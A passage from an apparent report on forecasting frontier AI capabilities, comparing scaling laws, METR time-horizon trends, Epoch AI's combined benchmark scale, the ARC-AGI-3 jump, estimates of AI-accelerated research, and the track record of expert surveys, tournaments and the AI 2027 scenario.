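The researchers fitted this law to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and forecast runs up to 6.7 times larger. The forecasts were off by 2 percentage points on average, and by 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where the error was largest. In a direct comparison, the two methods that first predicted the loss and then used it to predict benchmark scores had errors about three times as large. The researchers attribute this to errors in the first stage carrying over into the second.

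But 6.7 times is a small extrapolation compared with the thousandfold one that OpenAI made for GPT-4. The largest run used about 4 × 10²² operations, roughly 1/2,500 of the 10²⁶ in California's definition of a frontier developer. The scaling law also depends on the training data. The researchers left out runs that scored less than five points above chance, so the scaling law works for abilities that small models already have to some degree.

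Van Adrichem and colleagues gave hints to models that score near zero so that their results could be used in forecasts. They made each problem gradually easier, for instance by showing the model part of a worked solution, and fitted one formula to the combined effect of computing power and hints. Setting the hint to zero in this formula gives a forecast for the original test. From Delphi models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, they forecast the GSM8K score of the model trained with 10²³ operations to within 3 points. The true score was 25.9%, and the forecast from a standard scaling law fitted to the same small models was 13 points too low.

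The hints for that forecast came from a second model, which had seen the solution and influenced the small model's choice of words. The method needs problems with known solutions, which become harder to find as models approach the limits of human knowledge. It also needs several copies of each small model. With only one copy of each, the average error rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. The team did not test the method on dangerous abilities, but suggests that a developer could replay part of a successful attempt at a long task and let the model finish it.

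Lourie, Hu and Cho also worked on an alternative to fixed formulas. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a small neural network trained on the records of 144 training runs to forecast scores on 66 tasks. For each new run, the network received the scores from the first 20% of training and data on how well the model was predicting individual tokens. Its forecasts for the remaining 80% were off by 1.99 points on average. A standard S-shaped formula was off by 3.56, even though the researchers gave it the true future loss. The network's uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate, with about 78% of results falling within its 80% prediction ranges. Its main drawback for planning is that the large run must be a fifth complete before it can make a forecast. The test models were also small, with at most 12 billion parameters.

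Another approach is to estimate what the best models achieve with a given amount of computing power, after their developers have finished improving them. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected results from thousands of models on six benchmarks. For each benchmark, they drew a curve that 98% of models should fall below, then checked it against models from the next few months. On four benchmarks, the share below the curve stayed within two percentage points of 98%. In mathematics, newer models kept scoring above the curve.

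Two points is a sizable error here, since it allows twice as many models above the curve as there should be. A flat line that ignored computing power had an average error of 3.6 points, compared with 2.2 for the curves. The researchers also tested the curves only at levels of computing power that they had already observed. Their results are evidence that the relationship lasts for a few months on some tasks, but not that it extends to larger models.

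### Abilities added after pre-training

Most of these forecasts leave out post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a product. This seemed to matter little for some abilities in 2023, when OpenAI found that GPT-4 did about equally well on multiple-choice exam questions before and after its training on human feedback. But by early 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that improvements increasingly came from post-training and from letting models use more computing power to work out an answer. The gains from longer reasoning were particularly large in mathematics, software engineering and science.

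The size of the gap depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues found that models fresh from pre-training were already close to the best finished models on tests of knowledge, but far behind on mathematics and following instructions. A pre-training forecast may therefore be least reliable for the kind of reasoning that a cyberattack requires. A law fitted to pre-training loss also would not cover reinforcement learning, such as the large run that OpenAI put on hold during the Astra pause.

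A developer could also post-train its small models and extrapolate the results, but results from small models can mislead developers about whether a technique works at all. Wei and colleagues describe how training models on tasks phrased as instructions made them worse if they had been trained with 7 × 10²¹ operations or fewer, and improved them only at around 10²³. Other researchers soon made the method work in smaller models of a different design, but a developer that relied on the first small tests would have missed the benefit.

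Tools and longer reasoning can raise a model's success rate without changing its pre-training loss. For example, a model that gets each step of a 20-step task right 90% of the time completes the whole task 12% of the time. If running its code or checking its work lets it fix half of its mistakes, its success rate rises to 95% per step and 36% on the whole task.

Some of these gains are predictable. Krajewski and colleagues extended their law to cover repeated attempts at programming problems, and its forecasts for larger models or more attempts were off by 2.8 points on average. But a developer can only include in its forecast the tools and reasoning time it expects people to use.

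### How much warning the method gives

The warning time runs roughly from the end of the small runs to the release of the large model. A developer that finishes its small runs a month before the large one starts, trains for three months and spends another three on post-training and tests would get seven months. OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4 came later in the process, since it made the loss forecast after the run had started. Hu and colleagues' neural network would give less warning still, because it can't make a forecast until the first fifth of the run is complete.

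Seven months is plenty of time to adapt an existing safeguard, but far too little to build protections like Anthropic's ASL-3 or to prepare for attacks by states. The forecast may also give only a benchmark score, leaving the developer to work out whether a model with that score would be dangerous.

A developer that expects to have 100 times as much computing power in two years can put that number into a scaling law today. But a scaling law describes one way of training on one kind of data, and the developer will probably have changed both by then. Forecasts over several years therefore rely more on trends across successive models, which include the effect of better methods.

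## Extending trends in benchmark scores and task length

Anyone can plot the test results of successive models against their release dates and extend the line, without inside knowledge of how a company trains its models. But the forecaster has to assume that progress will continue at some past rate, and there are several to choose from.

### How METR measures a time horizon

A single benchmark can't support a long trend, because scores stop at 100%. Sarma and colleagues observe that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning the best models score too close to the maximum to tell apart. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, instead uses the time horizon, which has no maximum. A model's time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

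*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a script, took seconds. One of the longer ones, speeding up a program for testing trading strategies, took eight hours. Professionals with about five years' experience attempted most of the tasks. The researchers used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length, and estimated the lengths of the 21 tasks that had no such times. Each model attempted each task about eight times.

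For each model, the researchers fitted a curve:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t*, and *β* controls how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which *p* is 50%. With a horizon of one hour and a *β* of 0.86, a model would complete 80% of 12-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks. Kwa and colleagues found similar gaps in practice, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

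The hours in a time horizon measure how hard a task is for a person, and models that succeed are usually several times faster than that, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Success rates also vary widely among tasks near the horizon. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Retrying would therefore help an attacker a lot on some tasks and not at all on others.

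The people timed were also new to the work. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on real problems from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained it, so a problem that takes a contractor an hour might take a maintainer 3 to 12 minutes.

### How the trend performed after March 2025

If the horizon grows exponentially, a forecaster can extend it with

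*H*(*t*) = *H*₀ × 2^(*t* / *d*)

where *H*₀ is the horizon today, *t* is the time from now and *d* is the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues estimated *d* at 207 days, or about seven months, for models released from 2019 to early 2025. They also saw signs of a faster pace since 2024, but had little confidence in it because only seven frontier models had come out in that time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) put the possible faster pace at four months.

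In March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about one hour. Twenty months later, the two rates give very different forecasts:

- seven months: 1 × 2^(20/7) ≈ 7 hours
- four months: 1 × 2^(20/4) = 32 hours

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Growth from one hour to 27 in 20 months is a doubling every 4.2 months. The forecast that assumed a seven-month doubling time was therefore almost four times too low, and the one that assumed four months was about a fifth too high.

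This comparison is inexact because METR had changed the tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new set has far longer and more open-ended tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) had already enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated 14 models. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, though the models had not changed. If the November figure shifted by that much, the seven-month forecast would still be too low, but the four-month forecast, which is now slightly too high, could become too low as well.

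### Where to start the line

The starting date matters more than the choice of tasks. The table uses the doubling times that METR published in January 2026 and applies each to a one-hour horizon:

| Models included | Doubling time | Horizon after 20 months |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 9 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 25 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 115 hours |

METR already had results from 2025 when it calculated these rates, so the table is not a fair test of what anyone could have forecast in March that year. But it does show that forecasts from the same data can differ widely depending on how long a record the forecaster uses. A longer record reduces the effect of unusually good or bad individual models but gives weight to years when progress was slower, while a shorter one reflects a change of pace sooner but is more affected by noise.

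In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, set a higher median forecast of 24 hours in case the pace had quickened, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. Within weeks METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and by March Cotra thought the January forecast was much too low (Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). But in November METR reported a horizon of 27 hours, close to the January median. The tasks had changed by then, so the forecast was only a rough success, but the outcome suggests that one startling result in February was not a strong reason to abandon it.

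At the faster pace, later milestones would arrive much sooner. Kwa and colleagues extended their trend to tasks that take a person a month, or 167 working hours, and their central estimate was mid-2029. From 27 hours, a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would reach 167 hours in under ten months, around September 2027. Even at the old rate of one doubling every seven months, it would reach 167 hours by mid-2028.

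At the new rate, a developer's safeguards would have to work on more capable models by the time they are ready. Over the 20 months that ASL-3 took, the horizon would grow about sevenfold at the old rate and 47-fold at the new one.

### When the tasks run out

A time horizon has no upper limit, but a given set of tasks can measure it only up to a certain length. If a model completes nearly all of the tasks, the researchers can't see where it starts to fail. They then have to guess how it would do on tasks they don't have in order to estimate the task length at which it would succeed 50% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR added a warning to its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was then using.

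Adding longer tasks is the obvious remedy, but someone has to time people doing them. The January 2026 set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five. *We're actually running out of benchmarks* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the time a person needs for a task at the limit of models' ability grows about tenfold a year. METR will probably have to rely more on estimated times, which makes the trend less certain for the longest tasks, where certainty matters most for forecasting.

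### Many benchmarks on one scale

The research organisation Epoch AI gets around saturation by joining benchmarks together. If models A and B took an old test, and B and C took a harder one, B's results make it possible to compare A with C. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

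where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is how sharply scores on that benchmark respond to capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A computer then finds the values that best fit all the scores at once. The units are arbitrary, so the researchers set the difficulty of one common-sense benchmark to zero. On this scale the original GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

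The best models had improved by about 0.55 units a year. Ho and colleagues extended this line to 4.4 units in October 2028, a gain over the best models of late 2025 equal to about three jumps from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. Capability on this scale also tracked METR's horizons closely, so they could convert one into the other:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69*C* − 4.58)

Under this formula, a gain of 0.55 units a year doubles the horizon about every four months. The researchers put the horizon for October 2028 at 17 weeks, with a range of 2.6 to 30 weeks. These appear to be 168-hour weeks, because the formula gives roughly 1,900 hours for a score of 4.4, which is most of a year at 40 hours a week.

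The forecast has been reasonably accurate so far. The same line reaches about 3.35 units in November 2026, which converts to a horizon of a little under 40 hours. METR's 27 hours corresponds to about 3.24 units, so by this measure the models were about two months behind the line. However, the researchers fitted the conversion to models with horizons of a few hours at most, and it may not be accurate at 27 hours.

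Ho and colleagues also tested their method on past data. A forecast made in September 2024 would have been slightly too low a year later, probably because developers then began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The researchers chose that date because it was the hardest for their method, so the small error is encouraging.

In simulations where the pace of progress suddenly doubled, the researchers could usually detect the change within two or three months, but they also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. In the real data, they found a break in April 2024, after which progress was 1.95 times as fast. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* later found acceleration on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can easily train models with reinforcement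 learning. It found no similar acceleration on a fourth measure, although the data were limited. Developers concerned about capabilities in biology therefore have reason to be cautious about a rate measured mostly on programming tasks.

A single number for overall capability also leaves out how models differ in particular skills. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on one that uses images. A dangerous skill might similarly be more advanced than the general trend predicts.

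### An audit of the public record

Fabricio Costa tried to forecast when AI would reach particular milestones, but gave up because the public evidence up to 12 August 2026 could not support the forecast (*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, 2026). Costa had wanted to relate models' abilities to the computing power used to train them, but only seven of the 62 systems in the sample had both a published estimate of computing power and a METR time horizon. Developers of closed models, which outsiders can't download, had mostly stopped disclosing enough to estimate computing power. METR had measured none of the 35 downloadable models in the sample.

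The record also depends heavily on METR, which supplied 73% of the quantitative results. Its 52 measurements are much weaker evidence than 52 independent ones would be, because they share tasks and methods and could all be wrong in the same direction.

Costa then compared METR's old and new task sets on the seven models measured with both. Each doubling on the old set corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. The change of tasks alone would therefore shorten a seven-month doubling time to 5.8 months. Seven models are too few to estimate this ratio precisely, and Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% difference would require about 31.

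The audit is less damaging to METR's trend than to some other forecasts, because the trend uses release dates and is not affected by missing data on computing power. Costa accepts that such a forecast can be useful. The 62 systems are a selection rather than a full list. Developers have private records of their own computing power and test results, so they may be able to make the forecast that Costa could not, but governments and outside researchers would have trouble checking it.

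### The jump on ARC-AGI-3

Near-zero scores on a hard benchmark can give almost no warning of a rapid rise. ARC-AGI-3, made by the ARC Prize Foundation, puts a model in an unfamiliar game without telling it the rules or the goal. At its launch in March 2026, people could solve every game, while frontier models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the foundation's standard setup.

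| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | OpenAI's preferred setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Frontier models at launch | Under 1% | |
| By July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Claude Opus 5 raised the record from 7.8% to 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. A straight line through the earlier scores would have reached about 15% by November.

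Under Epoch's formula, models could have improved at a constant pace while their scores barely moved and then rose sharply, which may explain what went wrong. Suppose that *α*(*C* − *D*) started at −5 in March and rose by 1.5 every two months. The score would have gone from 0.7% to 3%, 12%, 38% and then 73% in November. If the starting value had been −8, the score would also have been under 1% in March, but only 12% in November. Nobody could have used the launch results to tell which case applied. A forecaster would have done better to ignore the scores and start from the base rate, which is that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years.

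The trend is even harder to read because scores also depend on the setup, the software that connects the model to the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the official setup discarded the model's reasoning after every action. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older material, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 7.8% to 38.3%. For GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a standard score of 62.7%, while Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reports 99.9% with OpenAI's setup. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra also needed a special setup to score 100%. The higher score is often the relevant one for safety, because an attacker will use whatever software works best.

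Some of the improvement may be narrower than it looks. ARC Prize credits Opus 5's lead to better reasoning, but Anthropic developed the model after the test's format was public, and The Decoder suggests that Anthropic could have trained it for similar puzzles. On a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 only tied with two other models. If Anthropic did train for such puzzles, forecasters still have a problem, because a trend from before developers start to train for a skill is a poor guide to progress afterwards. Models went from under 1% to 70% in eight months, less than half the time Anthropic needed for ASL-3.

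### Test tasks and real work

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are too artificial, and its sample of people too small and biased, for the results to mean much. METR concedes much of the first point. Its tasks must have answers that software can mark, and they rarely involve other people, scarce resources or costly mistakes. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy ones.

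If METR's horizons are too long by a constant factor, its doubling time is still right, but the forecast dates are too early. A tenfold exaggeration is 3.3 doublings, which at four months each makes the dates about 13 months too early. If the exaggeration grows as tasks get longer, the doubling time is wrong too.

OpenAI's internal figures suggest that the exaggeration is large. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The 50% horizon on that work was therefore about three hours or less, compared with METR's 27 hours. The success rate varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing certain kinds of code.

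The horizon on this real research work still more than doubled from March to October. The October success rate on tasks of four to eight hours was 35%, higher than the March rate on tasks half as long. If this horizon doubles as fast as METR's, it is about a year behind the horizon on test tasks. Naam disputes that assumption in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finding that the horizon at 80% success on OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly from June to October than it would have if it had followed METR's trend, and that the gap is widening. Four months of data from one company can't settle the question, and the answer may depend on the success rate chosen.

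METR's newest tests also show a weakness in models' judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR staff asked models to design new tests of AI and found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This matters for forecasts of AI that can do research on its own, since choosing what to work on is a large part of research.

### AI that speeds up AI research

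The trend across past models reflects the help AI gave developers at the time. If that help grows, extrapolating the trend will underestimate future progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked for this effect with access to the company's confidential information. METR's central estimate, as reported in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports an estimate that AI's growing role in research could explain about 80% of the acceleration.

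On Epoch's scale, when progress is twice as fast, the horizon doubles in half the time. A horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year, while one that doubles every two months grows 64-fold. A developer that used the old four-month rate to plan a year ahead would prepare for models with an eighth of their actual horizon.

Public models show much less of this change. Their horizons double about every 3.6 months, only slightly faster than the four months METR suspected in 2025. thezvi points out that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump in the spring of 2026 and no lasting change in pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. A developer can therefore notice a change in its own models well before outsiders can.

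The estimate is still very uncertain. METR and Anthropic researchers both found that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other AI developers have to forecast without most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, because Anthropic redacted it on the grounds that it could help them move faster.

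## Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments on AI progress

Forecasters who extend a trend still have to choose where it starts and judge whether its pace will last. Some questions, such as when a company will declare its own model dangerous, have hardly any trend to extend, so forecasters rely on judgment. Surveys and tournaments record these judgments as numbers that anyone can later compare with what happened.

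### Collecting and combining judgments

Organisers usually recruit a panel and ask each member for probabilities, or for low, middle and high estimates of a quantity. Many panels include both subject experts and superforecasters, people with a proven record of unusually accurate forecasts across many subjects. A survey may ask its questions only once, but *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP, surveys experts and the public every month to track how their views change.

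Tournaments also reward accuracy, and the scoring rule has to make honesty the best policy. The Brier score does. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability *q* but reports *p*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The second term is zero only if the forecaster reports *q*. A forecaster who believes the probability is 30% expects a score of 0.21 if they report 30%, and a worse score of 0.25 if they report 10% or 50%.

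Researchers often combine answers by taking the median, so that a few extreme ones don't distort the result. Combining answers partly cancels out individual errors, but it can't remove an error that everyone shares, and the median can leave out the most accurate forecasts. Suppose five forecasters say 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%, and the event happens. Their average Brier score is 0.73 (lower is better). Their mean forecast, 15.4%, scores 0.72, and their median, 10%, scores 0.81.

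EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. A crowd's good general record is therefore not enough to show that its forecasts about AI are reliable.

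### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Over four stages of discussion, 169 superforecasters and experts forecast AI progress, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that the incentives rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

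By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Four of them concerned AI performance, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition maths problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
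| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the olympiad question, the superforecasters' Brier score was (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95 and the experts' was (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.84. Both are far worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have scored. The experts thought gold almost four times as likely as the superforecasters did, but their score was only a little better. The difference in probability could still matter, because a developer that prepares for anything above 5% would have prepared on the experts' forecast but not on the superforecasters'.

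Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence than one, which proves little. They are still weaker evidence than four independent surprises would be, because all four resulted from better language models.

General pessimism about technology doesn't explain the errors, because the same people were too optimistic about clean energy. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million.

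Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. However, individual participants did not beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. This was partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, but still did not beat the algorithm that extended the trend. Before paying for a panel, a developer should therefore ask what it would add to a simple extrapolation.

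The tournament also does little to show whose long-range forecasts to trust, because participants' short-term accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the probability they gave to catastrophe by 2100.

### The 2025 survey

AI Digest, a project that explains AI progress to the public, asked people to forecast how AI would change by the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the forecasts of the 421 participants. The second column in the table shows the best figures at the time, including the results of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which became known while people were still submitting forecasts.

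| Question | At the time | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human experts' score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
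| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasts for FrontierMath and RE-Bench were almost exact. The largest benchmark error was on Cybench, the test closest to a dangerous capability. Some forecasters had not extended the existing trend, and many misjudged how companies would behave, expecting them to withhold high scores to avoid scrutiny.

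The revenue forecast was also much too low, but only partly because the survey's starting figure was out of date. The correct figure for annualised revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling from the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, still far below the outcome.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were, under the first version of its safety framework. The median forecaster put the chances as follows:

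| Risk area | Change in rating | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Happened |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Happened |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Happened |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category |

The average Brier score on the three questions that resolved was (0.16 + 0.49 + 0.12) / 3 ≈ 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time. Three questions are too few to show a lack of skill, but these scores don't show the accuracy that the same people achieved on FrontierMath.

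The 30% forecast is the most important one for safety planning. Under OpenAI's definition, a model could reach "high" either by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by giving meaningful help to anyone with basic training. Many forecasters argued that a model would struggle to develop new kinds of threat, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But they also doubted that models would help novices much, and they were wrong about that. A 30% forecast was still enough warning for a developer that prepares once the probability reaches 10%, though not for one that waits until the danger is more likely than not.

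OpenAI removed the persuasion category from its framework in April 2025, so nobody could say whether the forecasters had been right on that question. Anyone forecasting a developer's own ratings therefore has to predict changes to its framework as well as to its models.

### Time, information or participants

The 2025 forecasts looked one year ahead, while most of the 2022 forecasts looked two or three. In a field that grows exponentially, errors about the rate of growth compound. If a forecaster expects something to double every year and it triples instead, the forecast is too low by a factor of 1.5 after one year and 3.4 after three.

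Many participants in the 2025 survey also had very recent information. The best FrontierMath score was 2% before o3. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 275 of the 413 people on the leaderboard submitted their forecasts after o3, when a score of 24% was already known. The 2022 participants, by contrast, stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

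AI Digest also drew different participants, recruiting mainly through X and its newsletter. Nearly three quarters of respondents reported professional or academic experience in AI, although most of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. People who expect rapid progress should forecast well in a year of rapid progress, even if they are not skilled forecasters.

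Within the survey, however, respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 gave higher forecasts but scored about the same as those who expected it later. Those with later timelines scored slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

LEAP offers a better comparison. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and joined the panel in August 2025, compared forecasts with outcomes in October 2026. His forecast of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 was higher than most (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). More than half a year before he made it, the AI Digest participants had forecast 40% by the end of 2025, and their forecast was still much more accurate. Differences in how the two questions counted scores might explain part of the gap, but it is good evidence that accuracy depends on who takes part.

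The LEAP panel was too cautious on other questions as well:

- On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd's above-average forecast was 23% by the end of 2026. Models reached 53% by the end of 2025.
- Most panellists expected a time horizon of three hours at 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and models reached it in April.
- Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. The two companies had $100 billion by July.

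This scorecard is biased toward finding forecasts that were too low. In October 2026, Todd could already identify end-of-year forecasts that actual results had exceeded, but not those that would prove too high in December. Todd's own revenue forecast of $225 billion may prove too high. Todd also chose which questions to discuss, so the scorecard is weaker evidence than a full scoring of the panel would be.

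His account of his own mistakes is still useful. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old and the new, but the faster pace continued. He also misread low scores. On an S-shaped curve, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it more like going from 10% to 12%. His forecasts became more accurate after he corrected both mistakes.

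LEAP can ask the same people the same question again, so it may eventually separate changes over time from differences between participants. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), LEAP first did this in 2026, with a question it had first asked in the summer of 2025.

### Grading a scenario

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story of how AI might develop until it far exceeds human abilities, with many predictions that readers can check. In February 2026, two of its writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo, compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they estimated that the quantities they could measure had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July they raised the estimate to about 75%.

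At 65% of the predicted pace, the 21 months from publication to the start of 2027 would become 32. The story's climax, in which AI takes over programming and then surpasses people at everything, would last from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of taking place during 2027. At 75%, it would last from about August 2027 to the end of 2028.

The 65% average combines very different results. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, had predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The group averaged by category because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75%.

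The graders were assessing their own work, and the story's qualitative predictions are easier to grade generously. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the original forecasts but expected slower progress, provides a partial check. In its *AI 2027 Update* (2026), FutureSearch found unnerving parallels with real events but acknowledged that a story's accuracy is hard to measure. In one parallel, training an AI to write code also made it good at hacking, a side effect that Anthropic reported in April 2026 for its model Claude Mythos Preview. A developer that took this part of the story seriously had a year's notice that better programming could bring cyber risks, even though the story's dates were uncertain.

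The annual State of AI Report has graded its own predictions for longer. Of its 69 year-ahead predictions from 2018 to 2025, 33 (48%) came true, 13 partly did and 23 did not. The predictions had no stated probabilities, so nobody can tell whether 48% is a good result, which depends on how likely they seemed when they were made.

### The revisions of late 2026

The largest surprise was in mathematics. In December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences took part in a survey that asked when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions with a million-dollar prize each. Todd reports that their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, AI seems to have solved one of the prize problems, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. By October it had solved hundreds of other important open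 problems. If the prize solution holds up, the median forecast was about 28 years too late.

LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked its panel for the probability that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem. Todd's own estimate for the end of 2027 was 7%. He had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers, like FrontierMath's, and problems that require new ideas. Many forecasts about dangerous capabilities depend on the same assumption when they distinguish passing a biology exam, which has known answers, from developing a new weapon.

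The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. During 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers moved later, to late 2029. In April 2026 he changed it to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence in them.

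Less than three months later, the group revised its forecast again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. Lifland's previous median for this milestone had been about 2030. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

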